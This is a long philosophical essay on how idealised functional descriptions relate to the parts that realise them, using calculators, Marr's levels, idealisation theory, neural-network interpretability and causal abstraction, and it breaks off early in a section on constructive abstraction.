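# Idealised functional models and approximate realisation: why the parts of a system only approximately carry out its high-level function

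## Functions, parts and levels of description

A functional description specifies what a system does or computes and what roles its parts play, but not how the parts are built. Biologists give one when they call the heart a pump, and psychologists give one when they draw a box for memory and an arrow for search. Realisation (or implementation) is the relation between such a description and the physical or numerical parts that carry it out. The description is usually idealised, so the parts match it only approximately, and "approximately" needs a careful definition.

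Strictly speaking, a pocket calculator only approximates addition, because addition applies to every pair of numbers, however large, and a calculator can hold only a limited number of digits. Casio's *Calculation Ranges, Number of Digits, and Precision*, a page from a calculator manual, gives a range that stops just short of $10^{100}$ and an error of one unit in the tenth digit for a single calculation, with errors accumulating over consecutive calculations. Texas Instruments' *Accuracy Information* describes a calculator that stores thirteen digits and displays at most ten. If a user divides 1 by 3 on it and then multiplies by 3, the stored result is 0.9999999999999. The display rounds this to 1, so the user doesn't see the error.

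A calculator that keeps thirteen digits also breaks the associative law of addition, under which grouping doesn't affect a sum. It computes $1 + 10^{13}$ as $10^{13}$, because the exact answer needs a fourteenth digit. So $(1 + 10^{13}) - 10^{13}$ gives 0, while $1 + (10^{13} - 10^{13})$ gives 1. Calculators do add, but in what sense do the parts of this one carry out addition?

### Analysing a capacity

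In *Functional Analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed an account of what it is for a part to have a function. The account begins with capacities, the things a system can do under the right conditions. To explain a capacity, one breaks it into simpler capacities, of the system or of its components, whose "programmed" exercise amounts to exercising the original capacity. "Programmed" means only that a flow chart could specify the organisation. An assembly line can make its product because each station can do its own task and the tasks happen in the right order. Similarly, each symbol in an electronics schematic stands for any object with a certain capacity, and the lines show how to connect these objects.

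Addition suits this kind of analysis well. At each place, the system adds two digits and a carry, writes down the last digit of the result, and passes the new carry one place to the left. A table of 200 entries (ten digits by ten digits by carry or no carry) specifies this step completely, and a row of components that can each perform it can add long numbers. Cummins holds that an analysis is more interesting the less sophisticated the simple capacities are, the more they differ in type from the capacity being explained, and the more the explanation depends on how they are organised. The one-place step is simpler than adding long numbers but is still a kind of addition. If the analysis continues down to transistors that switch on and off, the capacities also differ in type from addition.

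On this account a part has a function only relative to an analysis of some capacity of the system. The function of $x$ is to do $F$ if $x$ can do $F$ and the analysis adequately explains the capacity partly by appeal to that fact. Relative to an analysis of circulation, the heart's function is to pump. Its function would be to make a thumping noise if the analysis were of a capacity that depended on the noise. Critics say the account assigns functions too freely. An objection in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* is that a bit of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve seems to acquire a function. Cummins's standard of interest allows the reply that this analysis is of little interest, because the dirt's capacity to block the flow is about as complex as the capacity of the pipe that it explains, though some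 readers think the standard is vague.

For the calculator, the definition's generosity does little harm. The problems come from the word "can" and the phrase "amounts to". Each one-place component can do its job in all 200 cases, but the row of them amounts to an adder only until the places run out. One could state the capacity exactly by saying that the machine adds whole numbers whose sum has at most thirteen digits, but hardly anyone talks that way. In practice, people describe the function without the limit and accept that the machine only approximately carries it out.

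### Parts, activities and organisation

Cummins's analysis is incomplete as an explanation until someone finds the physical structure that has the simple capacities. Philosophers of biology centred their own account on that structure. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. In chemical neurotransmission, for example, one neuron releases molecules that diffuse across a gap and bind to receptors on a second neuron, changing its voltage. This depends on the two cells being close enough for diffusion, and on the order and timing of the steps. An explanation of the form A→B→C is incomplete if nobody can name the activity behind one of the arrows.

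Unlike a schematic, a description of a mechanism can't ignore what its components are made of, because the shapes and charges of the molecules make the binding possible. This account also allows more exceptions than Cummins's, since Machamer and colleagues count a mechanism as regular if it works the same way "always or for the most part".

Piccinini and Craver, in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011), argue that these two kinds of explanation are one kind at two stages of completion. They hold that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism, which becomes a full mechanistic explanation once the missing structure is filled in. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, sets out the replies. One is that a functional pattern can be more stable than the structures underneath it, because quite different structures can do the same job. Another uses a memory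 experiment that the psychologist Saul Sternberg published in 1969. Participants saw a list of numbers and then had to say whether a test number had been on it. Their answers took equally long whether or not it had been. A search that stopped at the match would have been quicker for numbers on the list, so they must have checked every entry. This explains the response times without mentioning neurons. Rumana concedes such cases and defends the sketch argument only for full explanations of individual pieces of behaviour, and only if tasks do not exist independently of the mechanisms that perform them.

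Sternberg's case seems to me to stand on its own as an explanation of what it was meant to explain. But it doesn't settle how a functional account relates to parts that fit it badly. To answer that, it helps to separate the questions one can ask about a single machine.

### Three levels for one sum

The computational neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines the computational level as the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures that approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers their physical realisation. One of Marr's examples was a cash register.

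At the level of the problem, a shopper's expectations determine what the register has to compute. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the items or on whether the shopper pays for them in one pile or two, and returning an item should cancel its price. These are laws of addition, and multiplying the prices would violate them. This level of description does not depend on how numbers are written.

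The algorithm depends on how the numbers are represented. To add 47 and 38 in decimal, we add 7 and 8 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, which gives 85. In binary, the same sum is 101111 + 100110 = 1010101, which has different symbols and more carries but the same result. At the level of implementation, transistors can run either procedure, and a child with a pencil can run the first.

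The result 0.9999999999999 comes from the choice to store a third as a string of thirteen digits, and it does not follow from any theory of arithmetic. A machine that stored the fraction as the pair (1, 3) would have returned exactly 1. The departure from the ideal answer is therefore evidence about the algorithm, and Ku and colleagues recommend using such departures as pointers to behaviour that needs explaining at another level. One level further down, the hardware can also depart from the algorithm, because voltages in a chip vary continuously. Digital designers take great care that every voltage in an upper band has the same effect as a perfect 1, which is why the algorithm describes the hardware so well.

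### Omission, idealisation and approximation

The calculator's functional description is partly false as well as incomplete, so adding more detail contradicts it rather than just filling it in.

Omission is leaving detail out of a description without saying anything false, as when a schematic shows a resistor but not whether it is carbon or metal film. Idealisation is describing a system in a way that is strictly false, usually to make it simpler, as when a student works out the fall of a ball as though there were no air. Levy (2018), in *Idealization and abstraction*, draws much the same distinction, calling omission "abstraction", and ties idealisation to what the person doing it knows and intends. By that test, an engineer who labels a block "adder" knowing its limits has idealised, while a customer who thinks the machine can handle numbers of any length has made a mistake, even if both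 use the same words.

An approximation is an inexact description. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, separates it from idealisation by asking whether a second system has come into the story. Norton's example is a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a thin medium. With $g$ for gravity and $k$ for friction, its speed obeys $dv/dt = g - kv$, which gives

$$v(t) = \frac{g}{k}\left(1 - e^{-kt}\right) = gt - \frac{gkt^2}{2} + \frac{gk^2t^3}{6} - \dots$$

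Keeping only the first term gives the approximation $v = gt$. This is also the exact speed of another body, one falling in a vacuum. That body is an idealisation, meaning a distinct, possibly fictitious system whose properties describe the real one inexactly. The error grows with time. With $g = 9.8$ and $k = 0.01$ in metres and seconds, $gt$ is too high by 0.5% after one second and by 58% after a hundred.

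An idealisation can always be turned back into an approximation by dropping the ideal system, in this case the vacuum. An approximation can't always be turned into an idealisation, because there may be no ideal system that it describes exactly. For example, the ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is $3/r$, which approaches zero as the radius grows, so zero is a good approximation for very large spheres. But there is no infinite sphere whose ratio is exactly zero, because the points on its surface would all have to be infinitely far from its centre.

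The calculator is one of the lucky cases. "It adds" is exactly true of an imaginary machine with unlimited places, that machine makes perfect sense, and Casio's error figures give some idea of how far the real one strays from it. (Philosophers disagree about whether a description that is false of the real machine can explain what it does.)

### The vocabulary of neural networks

An engineer drew the calculator's schematic before anyone built it, but nobody draws one for a trained neural network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn. Kästner and Crook (2024) conclude in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should study trained networks roughly as biologists study organisms, by splitting a capacity into sub-functions, assigning those to parts, and then trying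 to rebuild the system from those parts.

A network is a series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers) and puts out another, typically by the rule $h' = f(Wh + b)$, where $W$ is a table of weights, $b$ is a list of offsets and $f$ is a simple non-linear function. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. The weights and offsets are called parameters, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Training sets the parameters by gradient descent, which repeats the same step many times. Each step computes a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, works out how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the loss, and moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. In its basic form, the loss depends only on the outputs, so two networks with equally good outputs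 get the same loss, however well or badly organised they are inside.

The $n$ activations of a layer define a point in $n$-dimensional space, and one can measure how far that point extends along any direction. For example, the point (3, 4) extends 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Researchers care about directions because a network may encode a property in a combination of many units rather than in one unit devoted to it.

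Most current language models are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each position in the text. For each position, an attention head computes weights for that position and every earlier one, then brings in a mixture of their information according to those weights. Blocks called MLPs, which sit between the layers of heads, process each position separately. At the end, the model produces a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses a common test sentence, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Suppose "Mary" gets a logit of 14 and "John", the next highest, gets 11. The margin of 3 makes "Mary" about twenty times as probable as "John" ($e^3 \approx 20$). If disturbances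 inside the network shrink this margin without closing it, "Mary" still has the highest logit.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. If the network is drawn as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge wherever the output of one feeds into another, a circuit is a part of that graph. Definitions differ on what a circuit must do. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) requires it to be sufficient for the behaviour, whereas Sun and Toneva require a minimal subset that drives the behaviour, which excludes components that don't contribute to it. In an early case from 2020 and 2021, which Kästner and Crook discuss at length, Chris Olah and colleagues traced a curve-detecting circuit through five layers and some 50,000 parameters of an image classifier. They then built a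 replacement with weights set by hand, and it responded to images very similarly but not identically.

Ablation is the usual test of whether a component matters. The experimenter removes the component's contribution, or replaces it with its average or its value on another input, and sees what changes. If ablating one head cuts the margin for "Mary" from 3 to 1, the head contributed 2 to the margin under that replacement, though a different replacement may give a different figure. To test a whole circuit, one can ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains.

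Researchers analyse such a system in two directions, which Sun and Toneva call "top-down" and "bottom-up". Top-down analysis starts from a hypothesised function or algorithm and looks for parts that carry it out. With the calculator, this would mean writing down the carrying rule and then searching the chip for whatever holds the carry. Bottom-up analysis starts from the parts and builds up an account of what they do together. Here one would record which transistors switch and when, sort them into groups, and perhaps notice that one group holds a carry. Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), call the two approaches "what-then-where" and "where-then-what", and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) contrasts finding components for given roles with finding roles for given components.

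## How a functional description idealises a system

Both directions of analysis end in a description that is simpler than the system. The simplifying consists of a few operations, which an imaginary network makes easy to see. Suppose a network has learned the one-place step of addition, and one of its units has the activation

$$a = 0.9c + 0.01s + e,$$

where $c$ is 1 if there is a carry to pass on and 0 if there isn't, $s$ is the last digit of the result, and $e$ is leftover variation between −0.05 and 0.05. An analyst who writes "this unit holds the carry" has already simplified it in several ways.

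### Five operations

The activation $a$ varies continuously, although a carry is either present or absent. Without a carry, $a$ lies between −0.05 and 0.14, and with one it lies between 0.85 and 1.04. The analyst can therefore treat values above 0.5 as 1 and values below it as 0, and get all 200 cases right. This rounding is harmless if the next component in the network responds in the same way to 0.85 and 1.04, but if it responds in proportion to $a$, the error passes to the next place.

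Scientists treat much messier systems as discrete. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* (Rice 2018) describes a model of eiders, Arctic sea ducks that dive for mussels. The ducks often dive most at the start and end of their foraging period, when strong currents make diving least profitable. To explain this, Heath and colleagues divided a 372-minute tidal cycle into one-minute steps and current speed into 13 categories, although real tides change continuously. At each step, the modelled duck could dive, rest on the water or rest on the ice. The schedule that gained the most energy over the whole cycle, after subtracting the energy used in digestion, resembled the real ducks' behaviour more closely than the schedules from two simpler models.

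The analyst has also restricted the inputs. The claim about the carry unit covers pairs of digits, and nobody has checked what the unit does when one of the inputs is a letter. Similarly, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports that the circuit researchers found for sentences like the one about John, Mary and the drink breaks when the syntax changes slightly. If the analyst states the limits, the restriction is only an omission and the description may be exactly true. It becomes an idealisation when people drop the limits, for example by calling the John and Mary circuit "the circuit for indirect objects".

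A third operation is to set small influences to zero. In the carry unit, the term $0.01s$ never exceeds 0.09, so the analyst ignores it. This can go wrong, because an influence that is small at every point can still matter to the total, or to who is responsible for it. In 2021, for example, the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled the spread of nitrogen pollution and, to save computation, treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. Modellers later removed this cut-off because it put too much of the blame on farms (Sullivan 2024, *SIDEs*).

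The analyst counts $e$ as noise, which loses little if $e$ is unrelated to anything else. But suppose $e$ is +0.05 whenever the first digit is even and −0.05 whenever it is odd. It is still small and still averages zero over the 200 cases, but the unit now carries information about the first digit that another part of the network could use. R. A. Fisher, a founder of population genetics, applied the noise assumption to whole populations. Rice (2019), in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, explains that Fisher treated what happens to individual organisms as random and statistically independent. Under that assumption, the population's traits follow a bell curve, and a biologist needs only its mean and variance.

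Finally, a description can average over different implementations. If someone trains the imaginary network again from another random starting point, the carry may end up spread over two units. "The network computes a carry" is true of both versions because it leaves out the carry's location. *Leveraging Distortions* (Rice, 2022), a reply to critics of a book with the same title, gives two examples from other sciences. Ecologists sometimes treat a forest canopy as one giant leaf, and economists use a single big consumer to represent everyone in an economy.

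An average can misdescribe every member of a group. If half of a set of networks add by carrying and the other half look up the answers in a table, no network in the set works like the average one. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a related worry about jade, a name that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. They share some properties, such as toughness and a green colour, but are different materials with different causal powers. According to Rumana, Kim concluded that we can't safely extend a generalisation about one mineral to the other.

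### Three reasons for idealising

Scientists perform these operations for different reasons. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) sorts idealisations by the practice they belong to and how that practice is justified.

Galilean idealisation leaves out complications to make a problem easier to solve, and the modeller expects to put them back later. Weisberg took this category from Ernan McMullin's 1985 account of Galileo's methods. McMullin thought that restoring the complications also tests the original model, because if they change the result little, the simplified model already fitted the real structure fairly well.

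Minimalist idealisation keeps only the core causal factors behind a phenomenon. A modeller may leave a false assumption in permanently because it shows which factors don't matter. For example, textbooks explain Boyle's law, that the pressure of a gas rises as its volume shrinks, by assuming that gas molecules never collide. They do collide, but a gas at low pressure behaves as if they didn't. Michael Strevens, whose theory of explanation is the standard example of this view, says that only "difference-makers" belong in an explanation. Roughly, a factor is a difference-maker if removing it from a correct causal model means that the model no longer implies the phenomenon.

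In multiple-models idealisation, scientists keep several models with different distortions and don't expect to replace them with a single best one. For instance, physicists have models of the atomic nucleus that contradict each other about the same features. In *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, Walmsley argues that Weisberg's minimalist kind of idealisation is too minimal and that his multiple-models kind misdescribes ensemble modelling, an important current practice of using many models together.

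The same operation can be a different kind of idealisation depending on why the analyst does it. Dropping $0.01s$ is Galilean if the analyst does it to make the equations easier, but minimalist if they do it because they think the last digit makes no difference to the carry, which is a claim that could be wrong. Averaging over implementations is usually minimalist too, since it implies that the differences between them don't matter to the function.

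The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, shows McMullin's test at its best. It relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas as though the molecules took up no space and exerted no forces on one another. Physicists can put the interactions back with the virial equation,

$$\frac{PV}{nRT} = 1 + B\frac{n}{V} + C\frac{n^2}{V^2} + \dots,$$

in which $B$ reflects interactions between pairs of molecules, $C$ reflects interactions among three, and so on. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, $B$ is about −120 cubic centimetres per mole. A mole at atmospheric pressure fills about 24,500 cubic centimetres, so the first correction is about −0.5%. If one squeezes the gas into a tenth of that volume, the correction grows to about −5%. Sullivan adds that the ideal law stays useful even though physicists could do without it, because the longer equation hides the fact that interactions hardly matter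 at low pressure.

Few idealisations are so easy to undo. *Deidealization* describes four groups of difficulties in making a model more realistic, including having to recompose or reformulate it, and concludes that it is often misguided to think of the process as simply reversing the idealisation. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, think that philosophers have themselves idealised the process. They argue that comparing a model with somewhat more realistic theory can justify its use, even if nobody can remove every falsehood. For the imaginary network, one such check would be to replace $a$ with exactly 0 or exactly 1 and see whether the sums stay the same.

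### Rules that fit approximately

Philosophers and psychologists discussed a version of this issue in 1988 with regard to neural networks. Connectionists were using networks to model the mind, while an older tradition explained thinking as the manipulation of symbols by rules. *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*, by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, proposed that these rules describe the networks only approximately, and that the exact laws govern units and their activations. In this view, symbolic rules relate to the exact laws roughly as Newton's mechanics relates to quantum mechanics. They work well under certain conditions and less well outside them.

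One of Smolensky's examples was a network that answered questions about a simple electric circuit, such as whether the current falls when a resistance rises. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network would answer as if it were applying Ohm's law, although no component stored the law as a rule and looked it up. If it had too little time or the question was inconsistent, its answers would depart from the law, but the equations for its units would still describe them.

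Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn disagreed in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, also from 1988. They observe that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbol system is guaranteed to have this property because it builds both sentences from the same pieces by the same rules. A network need not have it, and one that lacks it is a poor model of a human mind. If a network has the property because its units carry out symbolic operations, then it merely implements a symbol system, as transistors implement a program, and the symbols account for all of the psychology.

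Both sides can accept that a symbolic description of a network leaves things out, but they disagree about whether it is also false. Fodor and Pylyshyn think the description can be exactly right at its own level, and that any failures are due to the hardware, which may run short of memory or break down. Smolensky thinks the description has errors even when nothing has broken down. Looking at a system's mistakes may not settle the disagreement, because a system with the right rules can still make mistakes when its memory is limited. Linguists have long explained people's trouble with deeply nested clauses this way, and Griffiths and colleagues point out that the same explanation could apply to some of the failures of neural networks on long inputs.

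Griffiths and colleagues return to the dispute with evidence from modern networks. They examine three supposed signs of symbols in the mind: combining familiar pieces in new ways, producing an open-ended range of new sentences, and learning from few examples. Networks now do all three to a considerable degree, though new architectures alone don't account for this. In earlier experiments, networks trained on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalise systematically. Training on many small learning problems, a method called meta-learning, worked better and produced networks that match people's uneven behaviour more closely than purely symbolic models do. Both people and language models also judge the validity of an argument less well when their knowledge of the world interferes.

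They propose moving symbols up to Marr's computational level, where symbolic systems describe the problem that a mind or a network has to solve. Networks give an increasingly good account of how it approximates the solution. Symbols still help to explain the behaviour because these networks learned from language, code and mathematics, all of which symbolic systems generate. This view agrees with Smolensky about the algorithm but gives symbols a more secure role than they would have as merely approximate rules.

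The evidence is mostly about behaviour, however. It undermines the inference from symbolic behaviour to symbolic machinery, but it leaves open whether some networks have developed symbolic machinery. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the truth to lie between networks that implement symbolic systems outright and networks so different that the theory no longer needs symbols. They call for research on how networks work internally and for a philosophical account of when one system implements another.

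### Is a functional description only a sketch?

Piccinini and Craver argue that if a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism, it gets its explanatory force from that mechanism. The philosopher David Kaplan, writing partly with Craver, turned this into a condition on models. A model explains a phenomenon to the extent that its variables correspond to identifiable components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism behind it, and the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among those components. The condition is attractive because it separates models of how a system works from models of how it might work. For example, two programs can produce the same sums by different methods, but only one of them can describe how a given calculator produces them.

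Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, thinks the condition rules out good explanations. Psychologists and neuroscientists often explain an ability by finding a mathematical function that the system computes. For example, people can hold their eyes still in any position for twenty seconds or more, even in complete darkness. The usual explanation is that a network in the brainstem integrates eye-velocity signals, adding them up to keep track of the eyes' position. The model contains an integrator but doesn't map its variables to particular parts of the network. Egan holds that it still explains the ability, because it makes sense of otherwise disordered inputs and outputs and predicts the outputs for inputs that nobody has tried. The explanation does depend on some facts about the surroundings, because integrating a signal only helps if the signal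 really is a velocity.

Egan also says that for a system to compute addition, there must be a mapping from its physical states to numbers under which the states for $n$ and $m$, occurring one after the other, cause the state for $n + m$. These may be states of the whole system, so no number needs its own part. Any real machine, like the calculator, meets this definition only up to a limit. The integrator is also idealised, since a perfect one would hold the eyes still forever. So Egan's functions need a notion of approximate fit as much as the mechanists' parts do.

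The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf defends psychological models more broadly, including those that do divide a system into parts. *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* stresses that such models differ from those of neuroscience in their basic concepts, the experiments that test them and the theories they come from, so they may not fit smoothly into the mechanists' framework. A shorter piece, *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, leaves open how far psychological and neural models can differ in the causal structure they describe, and what to do when they conflict.

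Egan reports from correspondence with Kaplan that the condition requires only some of the variables to map onto components, so a partial mapping gives a partial explanation. Piccinini and Craver also allow that the neural basis of a functional component may be too spread out for researchers to localise. These concessions make the view easier to believe, but they also weaken the requirement, because few successful models will fail it if a pattern scattered across millions of neurons counts as a component and only some of the variables need one.

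Barberis (2013), in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, argues that mechanists must give up one of their claims whether or not they count generality as a virtue in mechanistic explanation. Modellers often can't have both great generality and great precision. For example, a description of memory that covers many kinds of brain will be vague about the cells in any one of them. If generality is a virtue in mechanistic explanation, then a functional analysis that gives up detail to gain generality is not a defective explanation. If it isn't, functional analysis has different aims from mechanistic explanation and is not a kind of it. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* makes a related complaint, that Piccinini and Craver support a premise about what functional analyses are by appealing to what they ought to be.

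The word "sketch" fits omission better than idealisation. Completing a sketch means adding lines, which can leave the existing ones unchanged, but adding detail to an idealised description means changing part of it. For "this unit holds the carry", that means replacing a 1 with numbers between 0.85 and 1.04. For the integrator, it means allowing for drift in eye position. Mechanists can reply that they meant a rough sketch, which can be corrected as well as completed. They then need to say how much correction a description can take before it counts as a sketch of something else.

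Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins suggested one standard in *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience* (2021), which defends artificial neural networks as mechanistic models of the brain. No two animals have exactly matching neurons, so neuroscientists who compare individuals already use looser mappings between groups of cells. Cao and Yamins propose using the same kind of mapping between a model and a brain. They also require the model to be detailed enough to run, so that it produces the behaviour as well as describing it. This standard is sensible because a model doesn't have to resemble a brain more closely than another brain does. Whether a model meets it still depends on which mappings one allows, and a flexible enough mapping can make unlike systems match.

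### Can a false description explain?

A functional description may be partly false as well as incomplete. Some critics of explainable AI think that a false description of a network can't explain it. They object to explaining a complicated model by fitting a simpler one to it. LIME, for example, approximates a model's output near one particular case with a linear equation, and uses the coefficients to indicate which features mattered most.

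A hypothetical bank's model gives each applicant the score $f = s - d^2$, where $s$ is salary and $d$ is debt in suitable units. Near $d = 3$, the best linear approximation is $g = s - 6d + 9$. At a debt of 3.1, the debt part of the true score is −9.61, and the approximation gives −9.6. At a debt of 10, the values are −100 and −51 respectively.

The critics argue that the simple model offers a rationalisation and not a real explanation, because it runs a different algorithm from the original and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalisation objection. Fleisher replies that idealised models throughout science differ from their targets in the same ways, and that scientists gain a great deal of understanding from them. A model can aid understanding without agreeing perfectly with the original or using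 a similar algorithm. An applicant with a debt of 3 can use the equation $g$ to work out how much a little more debt would hurt, although the bank's computer never multiplies anything by 6.

This reply shows that falsehood alone doesn't disqualify an explanation, but not that any particular false explanation is good. Sullivan accepts the comparison with science and asks what makes an idealisation succeed. An evaluator first has to state the idealisation's purpose, then the scientific practice it belongs to, the ideals of that practice, rules that make those ideals measurable, and the form in which users will see the explanation. For minimalist idealisation, the central rule is to distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. "Idealisation failure" occurs when a method breaks the rules of its own practice. In the bank example, the linear equation fails if someone uses it to advise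 an applicant with a debt of 10.

Sullivan concludes that the leading methods of explaining AI decisions often fail. In one test that Sullivan cites, even the best method of ranking features only approached 85% agreement with the model it was explaining, and LIME often did worse. In another study, researchers made LIME and a similar method, SHAP, omit the feature that mattered most to a decision. The second finding is worse for a minimalist, who needs an explanation only to identify the difference-makers. An explanation might still do that while disagreeing with the model in 15% of cases, but not while omitting the main difference-maker.

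Fleisher's defence and Sullivan's test both assume that an idealised model can describe the relevant features of a system accurately and distort only the irrelevant ones. Rice denies that most idealised models can be divided this way. The division requires three assumptions: that one can separate the real system's relevant features from its irrelevant ones, that one can separate the model's accurate parts from its inaccurate ones, and that the accurate parts match the relevant features while the inaccurate parts distort only the rest. Rice does not dispute the first assumption but argues against the other two.

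Rice uses the ideal gas law as one of his cases against separating a model's true parts from its false ones. The law's derivation uses statistical methods that apply only if the molecules move randomly and don't interact. Without those assumptions there is no derivation, and so no true part left over. The virial equation is a good reply. Its first term is the ideal gas law and its other terms measure that law's error, so nobody has to decide which sentences of the derivation were true. But this reply only addresses the size of the error in the result, so Rice can still say that the model is false throughout as a picture of the gas.

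Rice argues against the third assumption using the Hardy–Weinberg model from genetics. If two variants of a gene have frequencies $p$ and $q$, the three possible pairs settle at $p^2$, $2pq$ and $q^2$. With $p = 0.6$, these are 36%, 48% and 16%. The model assumes random mating, an infinitely large population, and no selection, mutation or migration. Every real population is finite, so chance makes its gene frequencies drift. The assumption of infinite size therefore distorts something that does make a difference.

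The error from assuming an infinite population depends on the population's actual size. In a simple model of random inheritance among $N$ individuals, chance typically changes $p$ by about $\sqrt{pq/2N}$ in a generation. When $p = 0.5$, this is 0.05 for 50 individuals and 0.00005 for 50 million. Jay Odenbaugh objected to Rice that biologists can make the Hardy–Weinberg model more realistic by dropping the infinite population or adding selection. Rice answered that this destroys the equilibrium that biologists were using, and that the added selection would also be idealised. The formula for drift is idealised too, because it assumes random mating, but it is still good enough for biologists to judge when a population is too small to treat as infinite.

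In *Author’s Reply to Zoe Drayson*, a defence of the book *The Idealized Mind* (2025), the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff instead argues that the infinite population is a mathematical tool, neither true nor false of real populations. It removes chance and so provides a baseline, and departures from that baseline indicate selection, non-random mating or something else the model left out. Unlike Rice, Kirchhoff thinks that most models have idealised and non-idealised parts, and that only the non-idealised parts represent anything. A functional description could serve as a baseline in the same way, whether or not it explains much.

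Rice's own account of how false models explain relies on universality, the fact that systems made of very different things can show the same large-scale behaviour. In a lattice gas model, point particles sit on a hexagonal grid and can move in only six directions. At each step they move to the next node, and if their momenta there cancel out, they turn through 60 degrees. The model reproduces many patterns of real flow, although no real fluid works like this. According to Rice, physicists use a further mathematical technique to show that most of the details that distinguish one fluid from another don't affect these patterns, which is why a model with the wrong details can explain them. The technique treats the number of particles as infinite, so in this case the explanation fails without the idealisation.

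D'Alessandro, who reviewed *Leveraging Distortions* in 2022, finds much of this convincing but notes that Rice rarely quotes scientists who say that such models explain anything. Defenders of the usual view could deny that the models do. D'Alessandro also thinks Rice applies his standard unevenly. Rice denies that the economist Thomas Schelling's model, in which mild preferences about neighbours divide a city, comes close to a complete explanation of segregation in any real city. But Rice counts the lattice gas model as explanatory, even though it isn't complete either.

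How accurately a functional description must represent a system's parts depends largely on what one wants to explain. Rice requires a model to capture correctly how a system's behaviour would change if conditions changed, but allows it to do so for the wrong reasons. That standard is adequate for fluids, because physicists do not conclude from the lattice gas that water molecules turn through 60 degrees. It may also be adequate for someone who only wants to know why a network's sums come out right. But "this unit holds the carry" is a claim about the unit, and it is false if the sums come out right for some other reason.

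## Exact and approximate abstraction, defined and measured

"This unit holds the carry" is a claim about cause and effect. If it is true, forcing the unit into the state it has when there is a carry should affect the sum just as a real carry would. Causal abstraction is defined by tests of this kind. A simple causal model of a system (the high-level model) abstracts a more detailed one (the low-level model) if interventions on the low-level model have the effects that the high-level model predicts. The match can be exact or approximate, and how good an approximate match looks depends heavily on how it is measured.

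### Causal models and the two maps

A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a mechanism for each variable that sets its value given the values of others. To run the model, one starts with the variables that depend on no others, then computes the variables that depend on them, and so on. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves the other mechanisms alone. Suppose a model's variables are two whole numbers, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and their sum, $Y$. Setting $X_1$ to 17 and $X_2$ to 15 makes $Y$ 32. Setting $Y$ to 50 changes neither $X_1$ nor $X_2$, because neither depends on $Y$.

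Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare this model with a cruder one that adds only multiples of ten. To relate the two, one needs a pair of maps. The state map $\tau$ translates a complete state of the low-level model into a state of the high-level model. In this case it rounds each number down to a multiple of ten, so (17, 15, 32) becomes (10, 10, 30). The intervention map $\omega$ translates interventions, so that setting $X_1$ to 17 becomes setting it to 10. The high-level model $H$ is an exact transformation of the low-level model $L$ if intervening and then translating always gives the same result as translating and then intervening:

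$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}) \quad \text{for every allowed intervention } i.$$

Here $L_i$ is the low-level model after the intervention $i$, and "Run" gives the resulting values of all the variables.

The crude adder passes this test for 12 and 15, because the true sum, 27, rounds down to 20 and the crude sum is 10 + 10 = 20. It fails for 17 and 15, because 32 rounds down to 30 but the crude sum is still 20. It fails whenever the last digits produce a carry, so it isn't an exact transformation. By contrast, a description of a computer in terms of its machine instructions can be an exact transformation of a description in terms of bits in memory, even though it leaves out much of the detail.

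### Constructive abstraction

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformations for probabilistic models in 2017. Under their definition, the two routes must lead to the same probability distribution. Beckers and Halpern object in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) that this definition also relates models that differ in important ways.

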